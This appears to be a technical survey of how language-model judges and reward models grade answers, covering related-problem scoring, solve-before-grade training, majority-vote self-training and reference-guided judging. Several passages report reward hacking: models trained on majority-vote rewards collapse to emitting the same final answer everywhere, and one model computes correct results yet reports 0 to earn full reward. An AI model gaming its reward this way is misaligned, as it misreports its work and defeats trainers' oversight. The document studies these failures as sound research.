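These figures measure only whether judges gave the same verdict. HealthBench has only two substantive verdicts, "met" and "unmet", so two judges that both choose the wrong one always match. The 55.8% means that the language models were also wrong on more than half of the items that Jev got wrong, possibly for different reasons. It can't be used to estimate q for judges that write and compare solutions to maths problems.

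A very different type of model can be a poor backup. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to one of these language models. Its accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than that of the best single judge.

### Grading a solution by what it helps a model solve

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores a candidate solution by how well it helps a model solve related problems, rather than by comparing it with the judge's own answer. The model is given the original problem and the candidate solution as a worked example, then asked to solve related problems whose answers are known. The candidate's score is the share of attempts that succeed. The idea is that a correct solution contains a method that carries over to similar problems, while a wrong one is more likely to mislead.

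One of their problems asks for a number connected with a reflection group of type D8, a structure from algebra. The correct answer is 11,504, but one candidate confused two kinds of object and got 170. A related problem asks for the same quantity for a group of type E7, so a model that copied the candidate's method would probably fail there too. Each attempt is checked against a known answer, so a candidate gains nothing from sharing the model's misconception.

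University mathematicians wrote 70 research-level problems and up to two related problems for each. Every original problem had one expert solution and nine written by language models, of which four were correct and five wrong. Son and colleagues compared their method with a plain judge that scored each solution from 1 to 10. They ran both 64 times per solution and used about the same amount of computation. The results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, were:

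| Measure | Plain judge | Score from related problems |
|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked solution is correct | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| A correct solution outranks a wrong one (AUC) | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| The expert's solution outscores the average wrong one | 48.6% | 82.9% |

Random scores would give about 50% on each measure, so the plain judge failed to recognise the experts' solutions as better. The experts' solutions were often terse, and Son and colleagues suggest that judges gave too much weight to length and conventional formatting. AUC also improved by 2 to 10 points for the other three models they tested.

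The advantage was greatest on problems the model could rarely solve. On those problems, the plain judge's scores for correct and wrong solutions became increasingly similar, while the scores from related problems stayed further apart.

The related problems have to be of the right difficulty. A model that can already solve them will succeed whatever example it sees, so this method would reveal almost nothing about a solution to the problem of Leo's apples. Stronger models will therefore need harder related problems. But if the problems are too hard, even a correct example won't help. On a set of easier contest problems, GPT-OSS-20B ranked a correct solution first 93.5% of the time as a plain judge, compared with 85.6% using related problems.

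The score also measures how useful a solution is, which isn't quite the same as whether it is correct. A solution with the right method and a mistake in the last line could help as much as a perfect one, and a correct solution that skips most of its steps could help very little.

Finding suitable problems is expensive. Writers received about $600 for each set of a problem, its variants and their solutions. Son and colleagues also tried related problems taken from earlier papers or written by a language model. On these, GPT-OSS-20B ranked a correct solution first 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 43% to 45% as a plain judge. But they accepted an answer to a related problem as correct when three leading models agreed on it, and they used a language model to label the candidate solutions. Shared errors could affect both steps, and Son and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets can't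 establish the method's accuracy on their own.

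## Training judges to solve before they grade

A judge prompted to solve the problem first may still copy a mistake from a candidate answer into its own solution, or solve the problem correctly and then pick the wrong answer. Training may reduce both failures, because a developer can reward the judge for good solutions as well as good verdicts.

The judges in these experiments are mostly generative reward models. A reward model grades answers, and developers use the grades to train another model. Older reward models output only a score, while generative ones write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

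When reinforcement learning rewards a judge for correct verdicts, the judge grades the same answers many times, and a program compares each verdict with a known label. Training then makes reasoning that led to correct verdicts more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely.

Guesses on pairs earn the reward half the time, so this can also reinforce bad reasoning.

### Solving the problem, then picking the wrong answer

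Sun and colleagues measured the solve-to-judge gap of 12 judges on questions from MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA. Each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. On average, the judges chose wrongly on 13.9% to 37.3% of the questions they could solve. (The caption to the paper's main chart gives a narrower range, 14.9% to 35.2%.)

In one example, the point (4, 7) is on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must be on y = f(x). Substituting x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2. The point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. One candidate answer follows these steps. The other also reaches f(8) = 2, but then halves the original x-coordinate, which gives the point (2, 2) and a sum of 4.

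Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 10 when given only the question. As a judge, it approved the halving step, objected that (8, 2) did not follow from the equation, and chose the answer 4.

This model had the largest gap, 37.3%. A judge that picked at random would have a gap of 50%. On MATH, the model chose correctly on 66% of the problems it could solve. Its overall accuracy implies that it chose correctly on about 68% of the problems it couldn't solve, so being able to solve a problem seems to have made no difference to its accuracy as a judge.

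Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models solving problems less well when they are judging, which fits the idea that visible answers interfere with the judge's own work. Models trained to reason at length did better even without training as judges. The gap was 29% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but 16% for a model of the same size that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

Putting the correct answer in the prompt raised average accuracy to between 93% and 97% for the 32-billion-parameter judges. The 7-billion-parameter judges reached only 83% to 92%, so some of their mistakes came from failing to use the answer in the prompt.

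### S2J's two rewards

S2J (Solve-to-Judge) trains the judge with a recompute prompt, so the judge writes its own solution while seeing both candidate answers. The judge receives a reward of 0.5 for a correct solution and 0.5 for a correct verdict.

For questions with an answer key, a program checks the judge's solution. Creative writing and other subjective tasks have no key, so a separate reward model scores the two candidates and the judge's own response. The judge earns the 0.5 solution reward if its response scores closer to the candidate people preferred than to the other one. For example, if the preferred candidate scores 8 and the other scores 2, any response scoring above 5 earns the reward. If the reward model scores the preferred candidate lower than the other, S2J treats the scores as unreliable and rewards only the verdict.

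S2J's reward doesn't directly enforce the link that Sun and colleagues describe between the judge's verdict and its solution. A correct verdict adds 0.5 whether or not the solution is right, and there is no bonus for consistency between the two. The link presumably develops because a correct solution makes the right verdict easier to find.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs covering mathematics, factual questions and human preferences. Its average accuracy on four judging benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 72.7%, and its solve-to-judge gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. The gap shrank most on MATH, from 33.7% to 12.1%, and remained large on GPQA, at 32.5%. On the f(2x) problem, the trained judge first worked out that the answer was 10, then found the mistake in the other response.

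The next experiment removed one reward at a time. PPE Correctness contains pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect, while PPE Preference contains pairs that people voted on.

| Reward during training | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% | 60.4% | 37.3% |
| Correct solutions only | 53.4% | 52.5% | 44.5% |
| Correct verdicts only | 62.5% | 62.7% | 30.4% |
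| Both | 65.5% | 64.3% | 21.1% |

Rewarding only solutions made the judge worse, probably because it could earn the full reward whichever response it chose. Rewarding verdicts produced most of the improvement on PPE Correctness. Also rewarding solutions added another 3 points there and reduced the gap by a further 9 points.

Training on only the maths pairs reduced the solve-to-judge gap to 20.9%, but accuracy on PPE Preference dropped to 54.7%, below that of the untrained model. Adding factual questions and human preferences restored accuracy without widening the gap. A small gap on maths and science questions therefore doesn't guarantee good judgment on other tasks.

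S2J's lead over other trained judges is modest. The best competitor of the same size averaged 71.3%. S2J scored 87.5% on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, one of the four benchmarks, while a judge called RISE scored 96.1%. Sun and colleagues call their method "self-evolving" because no stronger model wrote reasoning for the judge to imitate, but the training still used answer keys, human preferences and an existing reward model.

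A comparison with blind solving would have been useful. If a program compared the model's own answer with the two candidates, the solve-to-judge gap would be close to zero by design. With one correct and one wrong candidate, and a random choice when the solver's answer matches neither, the expected accuracy is

s + (1 − s)(1 − q) / 2

where s and q have the same meaning as in the earlier accuracy formula. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 66% of the MATH questions. With q = 0.3, blind solving would be right about 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the untrained judge. On questions with answers that a program can match, developers could therefore get much of the benefit without training. The case for S2J is stronger on tasks where a model has to make the comparison.

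### Earlier judges and the missing comparison

Training judges to write reasoning predates S2J. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to check a solution step by step and then say whether it was correct. They used the probability of a "Yes" answer as the score, usually averaged over 32 separate checks.

In one example, Tim cancels a $60 cable package, pays $10 for one streaming service and buys two others that normally cost $10 each, with 20% off. The candidate solution misses the word "each" and prices the pair at $8 instead of $16. A reward model that output only a number scored this solution 0.999. The trained verifier worked out the expected price of $16 at that step and scored the solution 0.0015.

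This verifier reworks individual steps while reading the candidate solution, instead of solving the whole problem before judging. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% of GSM8K problems with a single attempt and 93.4% when the verifier chose the best of several.

To create the verifier's training data, a model wrote example checks using a correct reference solution, which made errors easier to find. Zhang and colleagues then removed the reference before training the verifier, since it wouldn't have one when grading. They also found that training the verifier to write correct solutions improved its checking on every task they tested, although too much of this training made its checking worse. S2J's results fit this pattern, because practice at solving helped only when combined with practice at judging.

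*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a judge that solves some problems before grading. It first classifies the task as chat or reasoning. For a chat task, it writes a weighted list of grading criteria. For a reasoning task, which includes maths and code, it writes its own solution and compares both candidate answers with it. Training rewards only the verdict, with +1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one.

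Before that training, the judge learned from about 8,700 examples of reasoning by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, about a quarter of which reached the wrong verdict. OpenAI's o3 rewrote the incorrect drafts after receiving the correct verdicts.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, training the model with rewards for correct verdicts, without asking for a solution or grading criteria, raised accuracy from 86.3% to 94.4%. Asking for criteria on every task gave 94.2%. Sorting tasks by type and asking for a solution on the reasoning tasks raised accuracy to 96.3%. This last step adds at most 2.1 points, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of solving and sorting.

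Chen and colleagues built some versions of RM-R1 on DeepSeek's reasoning models and did not instruct them to solve the problem. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 91.8% on the maths questions in another benchmark, RM-Bench, while the version that had to write a solution scored 80.2%. This suggests that strong reasoning ability matters more than the instruction, but it isn't evidence against solving first, because the underlying models differ.

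Sun and colleagues also tested a version of RM-R1 built on the same 7-billion-parameter model as S2J. Its solve-to-judge gap was 31.2%, close to the 30.4% they found when they rewarded only verdicts. Much of the gap seems to remain when a judge is asked for a solution but rewarded only for its verdict.

| Comparison | Result | Why it doesn't isolate solving first |
|---|---|---|
| S2J with and without the solution reward | 3 points more on PPE Correctness | It tests a reward for good solutions, not the act of writing one |
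| RM-R1 with grading criteria for every task, then with task sorting and solutions | 2.1 points more on RewardBench reasoning | Two changes happen together |
| Generative verifiers with and without training on correct solutions | Better checking on every task | The verifier doesn't write a full solution before grading |

A cleaner test would be to train two judges on the same data, with the same reward for verdicts and the same amount of reasoning, and have only one write a solution first. The amount of reasoning should match because a judge that writes a solution may improve simply by writing more. Chen and colleagues found that judges graded better as the reasoning limit rose from 512 to 8,192 tokens.

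### Using the most common answer as the key

All of these judges learned from labelled examples, but a model can also supply the reference for its own training. Zhou's blind solver did this with one answer per question, while other researchers pool many.

*TTRL* takes the most common answer from 64 attempts at each question as the reference and rewards only the attempts that match it. This resembles a judge solving the problem blind and then checking whether the candidate's answer matches, except that one model is both candidate and judge, and the reference changes as the model learns.

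A model can learn from the most common of its answers because that answer is often more accurate than a single attempt. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives no particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A single attempt will probably be wrong, but the most common of 64 answers will almost certainly be right. Rewarding the model for agreeing with that answer makes it give the right answer more often.

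The maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the questions from each benchmark without seeing the answers. Its accuracy reportedly rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. After training, its single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority-vote answers. On MATH-500, it did almost as well as a model trained with the correct answers.

Not all of this improvement comes from better mathematical ability. On MATH-500, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B initially solved 26% of the easiest problems but 36% of the medium-difficulty ones, which is odd if ability was the limit. Training raised its accuracy on the easiest problems to 71% and cut its average response from about 2,300 tokens to 620. The model probably learned, in part, to stop rambling and state a clear answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes that some gains in this kind of training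 may also come from meaningless rewards or from test questions already in the model's training data.

The results were much weaker on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and the largest gain among the six main models was about 5 points. With only four options, wrong answers are more likely to form a majority. The models may also have lacked the necessary knowledge, which voting cannot supply.

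### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model answers the question about Leo's apples 64 times. It answers 11, which is wrong, 24 times and 17, which is correct, 20 times. The other 20 answers are all different wrong numbers. Because 11 is the most common answer, it becomes the key. The 24 attempts that gave 11 are rewarded, and the 20 correct ones get nothing. Only the other 20 attempts are graded correctly, since they are wrong and also get nothing. In the next round, 11 will probably be even more common.

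*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority rewards push a model towards always giving the answer that was most likely at the start, even if that answer is wrong. A solver trained this way therefore accepts all of its own errors.

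A more severe failure can affect even questions that the model originally answered correctly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems, using the most common of its 32 answers to each problem as the answer key. On separate competition problems, the model at its best was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained with the real answers.

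On the third and hardest set, known as DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed as agreement between the model's answers rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the maximum reward, because 32 identical answers always match the majority answer. The model trained with real answers continued to improve.

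*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science questions. When asked how much sucrose to add to 100 g of water, the model correctly calculated 68.4 g. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it included the correct formula in its working. Both times it gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward. Training had taught the model not to report the result, even though it could still do the science.

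These results seem to conflict with the stable improvement in TTRL. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the number of questions explains the difference. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a model can settle on an answer to each. All its attempts then agree, and it has nothing more to learn from the reward. With thousands of new questions, giving the same answer to all of them may be easier than learning to solve them. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on AIME 2024, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

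### Making the reference more reliable

Shafayat and colleagues found that they could stop training near peak accuracy by testing the model on a small labelled set, equal to 1% of the DAPO problems. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse and brought accuracy close to that of a model trained on the full set with real answers. They could pick these easier problems without an answer key by choosing those on which the model's answers mostly agreed.

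The third remedy was to generate all the majority answers before training and keep them fixed. This was more stable and gave similar accuracy. A fixed answer key can still be wrong, but the model can't change it to raise its reward, and giving the same answer to every question no longer earns a high reward.

Later methods try to catch wrong majority answers during training. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses rephrased versions of each question, on the idea that a sound answer should stay the same when the wording changes. Its voting accuracy stayed stable on three Qwen models, while that of ordinary majority training fell sharply. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, and using negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. The tool-verification method is the most direct defence against shared errors because it checks answers with outside tools,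 which can overrule the model's majority vote.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority vote also discards information. On hard problems, the correct answer may appear among the attempts without being the most common, and an answer key that keeps only the most common answer treats it like any other losing answer.

*Compute as Teacher* (2025) proposes writing a new reference instead of choosing an existing answer. A frozen copy of the original model combines all the attempts into one solution. Suppose one attempt at the apple problem correctly halves the 20 apples first but leaves out the pie, and ends with 22. Another adds the bag too early but accounts for the pie, and ends with 11. A vote between them could not produce the correct answer, 17, but a model could reach it by combining the first attempt's halving step with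 the second's pie step.

This method also works for essays and other answers that can't be compared by majority vote. Freezing the model that writes the reference stops it from drifting during training. But that model sees the attempts, so they can anchor it, and it started with the same knowledge and misconceptions as the model in training. If every attempt makes the same mistake, the combined reference may well repeat it.

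There is still no general way to tell in advance when pooled answers are safe to use. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) identifies the lack of a formal account as an obstacle to designing better methods.

### Training the judge alongside the solver

A frozen reference is stable, but it may become too weak to guide a model that keeps improving. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, address this by training three models together. A challenger writes difficult tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The judge outputs only a number, with no solution or reasoning, so *J-Zero* tests a different way of keeping a reward reliable than solving before grading.

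The judge learns from pairs of answers ranked by how the models produced them, not by the judge's own scores. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's because only the solver has trained to answer the tasks. In the other, the challenger splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. This combined answer counts as better than the solver's single-attempt answer.

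These assumptions are only partly true. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair. It preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% in later ones. It preferred the combined answer only 21% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, though this later rose to 70% to 80%. Many of the early labels were therefore probably wrong, mostly in the pairs with a combined answer.

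The system improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero, a similar system that uses majority votes, peaked after two. The table shows average scores for the 4-billion-parameter solver. The first column covers maths, general reasoning and instruction following, and the second covers open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

| Training method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
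| No training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero, with majority votes | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero with a judge that keeps learning | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The version with a frozen judge kept pace with the full version for about three rounds and then levelled off, which supports the idea that a solver can outgrow its judge. The frozen judge still beat majority voting, and it accounts for about two-thirds of J-Zero's advantage on tasks with checkable answers. The judge began as an existing reward model already trained on preference data, so although J-Zero needs no new data, much of its success depends on information the solver didn't generate.

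## Giving a weaker judge a stronger model's solution

Training a judge takes labelled examples and a lot of computation. For a developer who can call a stronger model, it is simpler to put that model's solution in the weaker judge's prompt. The judge still has to compare the candidate's answer with that solution.

Comparing 11 with 17 is easy, but other comparisons take some mathematics. The reference may give x² + 2x + 1 where the candidate writes (x + 1)², or list the same two solutions in the opposite order. A judge that doesn't recognise these as equivalent will reject a correct answer, however good the reference is.

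### How well judges of different sizes compare

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill almost in isolation. It pairs each of 1,000 reasoning questions, all with correct reference answers, with one right and one wrong response, so a judge that guesses is right half the time. A harder set contains 1,000 responses on which five leading judges disagreed. Human annotators labelled both sets.

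| Judge | Main set, no reference | Main set, correct reference | Hard set, correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.5% | 44.2% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 73.1% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0% | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.1% | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.9% | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.2% | 93.8% | 70.6% |

Qwen3-4B with the reference was 12 points more accurate than Qwen3-235B without it. The Qwen3 models above 4 billion parameters differed little at comparing. Sun and colleagues saw similar convergence when they gave judges the correct answer. But parameter count alone is a poor guide to performance, since Llama 3.3 70B barely beat Qwen3-1.7B. The smallest Llama model gained nothing from the reference.

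On the hard set, these judges are far from perfect comparison. About 71% of the responses are wrong, so a judge that rejected every response would match or beat nearly every model in the table. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did much better, at 87.9%. The scores of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B are probably too low, because both were among the five judges whose disagreements defined the set.

Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected correct answers that listed values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified. GPT-4o graded 93% of the main set correctly but only 78% of the equations. Special training helps, and CompassVerifier-3B, a small model built for this task, scored 90.0% on the main set and 84.6% on the hard set.

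Other tests also show that small models can be good at comparing an answer with a reference. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Qwen3-4B graded free-text answers to science and general knowledge questions against a reference with nearly human-level agreement. In *SLMJury* (2026), Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava gave 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters the correct answer. The best, Phi-4, was right 89.6% of the time, and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini reached 88.2%.

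Laddha and colleagues tested 13 judges on mathematics both with a verdict of at most ten tokens and with room for long reasoning. Eight did better with the short verdict, which makes sense if the task is mostly checking whether two numbers match. The judges' accuracies are less impressive than they look, because most of the answers were correct on at least some of the tests. On GSM8K, a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 89% of the time.

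### What better comparison is worth

The earlier accuracy formula assumed perfect comparison. Call its result A. Now suppose the judge misreads whether the answers match with probability 1 − m, regardless of whether the reference is right. Each misreading reverses the verdict, so

accuracy = m·A + (1 − m)(1 − A)

Replacing the judge's own reference with a stronger model's raises A, and the judge's accuracy rises by (2m − 1) times that increase.

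Suppose half the candidate answers in a benchmark are correct and two wrong answers match with probability q = 0.3. If the judge solves 50% of the questions and the stronger model solves 90%, using the stronger model's solutions as references instead of the judge's own raises A from 67.5% to 93.5%. The judge's accuracy rises from 65% to 87% if it compares answers as well as Qwen3-4B (m = 0.92), and from 58% to 70% if it compares them as well as Llama 3.1 8B (m = 0.73). At m = 0.5, a better reference doesn't change the judge's accuracy.

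### GPT-4o's references on open-ended tasks

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested references written by a stronger model on tasks with no single answer to match. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters used them to choose between pairs of responses.

The 1,385 pairs came from five datasets with human preference labels. Two were the ordinary and adversarial parts of LLMBar, and the others covered multi-turn conversations (MT-Bench), summaries written to specific instructions (InstruSum) and a mixture of tasks such as rewriting and closed question answering (HREF). Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, and its reported accuracy is its average across the two orders.

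Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts that explain how to use the reference. RefEval describes the reference as a successful and factually correct response, and instructs the judge to check facts against it, consider how closely each response matches it, and discourage material that goes beyond it. With RefMatch, the judge only decides which response is more similar to the reference, given what the instruction requires.

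| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LLMBar prompt | None | 72.3% |
| New prompt with grading criteria | None | 73.7% |
| LLMBar reference prompt | Judge's own | 73.3% |
| LLMBar reference prompt | GPT-4o's | 74.0% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o's | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o's | 79.1% |

RefEval beat the basic prompt by 6.8 points and the new prompt without a reference by 5.4. It helped on all five datasets, with gains over the new prompt ranging from about 3 points on the ordinary LLMBar pairs to about 7 on HREF and the adversarial pairs.

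The table also shows that, with the same LLMBar prompt, replacing the judge's own reference with GPT-4o's raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. The instructions on how to use the reference seem to matter more than which model wrote it. To separate the two effects properly, Shi and colleagues would also have needed to run RefEval with each weaker judge's own reference.

References also helped when the 11 judges scored one response at a time from 1 to 5. When the higher score decided each pair, the judges' average accuracy rose from 67.8% without references to 73.6% with them.

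References also raised the average agreement between two judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that a shared reference reduces variation between judges. But judges also agree more when they are more accurate. If two judges' errors on pairs were independent, the rise in accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1% would lift their agreement from 61% to 67%, a slightly larger increase than the one observed. The extra agreement therefore isn't separate evidence that the verdicts are better. A flawed reference could also raise agreement by leading all 11 judges to the same mistake.

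### Does the writer have to be stronger?

Judges also did better with references from four other leading models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) than with no reference. When each judge's final verdict was a vote over five of its verdicts, each based on a different model's reference, the score was about 1 point higher than the average for a single reference.

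A more revealing test used weaker writers. Two judges graded four of the datasets with RefEval, using references from GPT-4o, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo or the older 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2:

| Writer of the reference | Llama 3.1 70B as judge | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 83.4% | 73.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 85.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 73.5% |

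(The paper's text gives Llama's accuracy without a reference as 80.3%, which is its score on the adversarial pairs alone.)

Mistral Nemo is a much worse judge than Llama 3.1 70B, yet its references produced most of the gain that GPT-4o's did. Qwen gained almost as much from Tulu 2's references as from GPT-4o's. These differences are small and could partly be noise, but they suggest that on open-ended tasks a reference works partly as a second example of how to follow the instruction. It may remind the judge of a requirement that both responses should meet, and the model writing it doesn't have to be more capable than the judge to do that. But on a hard maths problem, a weak model's reference would more often contain the wrong answer.

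Shi and colleagues also tested whether better references help strong judges. They chose 23 adversarial LLMBar pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged while using its own reference, and an expert revised those references without seeing the candidate responses or the correct label. GPT-4o's accuracy on all 319 adversarial pairs rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B each improved by about 2 points.

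GPT-4o's gain amounts to about five pairs. It had failed on all 23, so the edits could hardly have lowered its score. It apparently still misjudged most of the pairs with an expert's reference, so a flawed reference was probably not the main cause of those errors.

### Does the weaker judge catch up?

The fair comparison for a reference-guided judge is the stronger model grading directly. A large improvement over the weaker judge alone doesn't justify using the weaker judge if the stronger model would grade more accurately. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) shows a similar pattern in models that correct each other's answers. Qwen3-8B added 33 points to Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in mathematics by reviewing its answers, but would have been another 6 points more accurate working alone.

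On Shi and colleagues' five datasets, GPT-4o scored 86.8% with the new prompt and no reference. Some of the weaker judges came close:

| Judge | No reference | GPT-4o's reference, RefEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.1% | 84.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% | 79.4% |
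| Mistral 7B | 61.2% | 69.6% |

None of the 11 judges reached 86.8%. Llama 3.1 70B came within a point of it with the reference, but was almost as close without it. Gemma 2 9B is the best evidence for transfer, because the reference closed about four-fifths of its gap to GPT-4o. The margin of error is about 2 points, so Gemma with the reference may be as accurate as GPT-4o on these tasks.

Smaller judges generally gained more. Those with at most 9 billion parameters rose from 70.5% to 77.1%, while the two largest rose from 82.3% to 84.0%. Across all 11, the reference closed about 40% of the average gap to GPT-4o. (The individual scores average slightly more than the group figures, so differences of a point or two mean little.)

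With a correct answer key, a weak judge can beat a much stronger one that lacks it. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* compares two small judges with Claude Opus 5.5 on its questions about solar cells. With the key, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B had kappas of 0.67 and 0.62, while Claude had 0.56 without it. When Claude also had the key, its kappa was 0.98, so the small judges were still much worse at comparing answers with the key.

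This does not show that references written by Claude would have helped the small judges as much. A program computed the key from more than 45,000 experimental records that the judges could not see. If a strong model can't work out the answers, its references will contain many mistakes too.

### Verified references and unverified ones

Krumdick and colleagues tested stronger-model references on their finance, maths and reasoning questions. They kept only the questions where people had confirmed that GPT-4o's answer was correct, and gave those answers as references to all five judges, including GPT-4o itself.

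| Reference | Kappa on all these questions | Where the judge had answered correctly | Where the judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Verified GPT-4o answer | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The verified references helped most when the judge had answered the question incorrectly, raising kappa from 0.22 to 0.52. They did almost as well in those cases as human-written references, which is good evidence that a correct solution from another model can make up for a judge's missing knowledge. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that whether a reference is correct matters more than whether a person wrote it.

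The 0.61 is much weaker evidence about references that nobody has checked. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions and 75% of the others correctly, so about 30% of its references would have been wrong on the full set. The test leaves out the questions GPT-4o got wrong. The remaining questions are also easier, and even judges without a reference do better on them.

Unverified references might have given a kappa of around 0.49, if we average the 0.61 with the 0.21 that judges scored with deliberately faulty references. This estimate is rough because kappas don't combine exactly and the faulty references also came from questions GPT-4o could answer. But it suggests most of the benefit could disappear if the references aren't checked. A direct test would be to give every judge all of GPT-4o's answers, right and wrong.

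Krumdick and colleagues also found a high error rate in references that other researchers were already using. MT-Bench supplies GPT-4's solutions to help judges grade its 40 maths and reasoning questions, and 15 of those solutions either were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. Invalid reasoning in a reference does little harm when the judge compares only final answers, but it could lead a judge that checks each step to reject sound working.

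GPT-4 is an old model, and current models would make fewer mistakes on these questions. But developers now test models on harder problems, where even the strongest model may often write incorrect references.

### When the judge does not follow the reference

A correct reference also doesn't help if the judge overrules it. *Judging Against the Reference* tests this with 13 judges and four sets of factual questions. It replaces the correct reference with a false answer that the judge has to grade by, so a candidate that gives the false answer should pass.

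On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was a plausible one. The judges mostly failed by rejecting candidates that matched the reference. Larger models didn't reliably do better, but newer or reasoning models did. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one.

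Changing the prompt helped only partly. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions with random replacements from 49 to 34 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased that loss to 66 points but reduced the loss with plausible replacements.

In these artificial conflicts, the judge is right and the reference is wrong. A stronger model's reference is more valuable when it contradicts a judge's wrong answer. On questions that each judge had answered incorrectly in the same experiments, judges graded about as accurately with the correct reference as with one that repeated their mistake. So judges may resist true references much less than false ones, perhaps because they are less confident in their wrong answers. This fits the finance study, in which human references helped judges on questions they had missed.

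On questions with short answers, a developer can avoid the problem by using a program to check whether the candidate's answer matches the stronger model's. But on *VerifyBench*, a widely used matching program called math-verify was right on only 67% of responses, compared with 92% for Qwen3-4B.

### One good answer among many

A judge can also follow a reference too closely. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked news summaries for errors. Its balanced accuracy was 0.769 when it had the original article. Adding a correct, human-written reference summary of the article lowered this to 0.618. With the reference summary alone, it was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it scored with neither.

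The judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had the reference summary. A good summary leaves out most of an article, so two good summaries may include different facts. The judge apparently treated facts missing from the reference as errors, even though they were in the article.

Two repeat runs gave almost the same result, but the experiment covers one judge and one collection of summaries. On questions with a single correct answer, the same judge improved with a reference.

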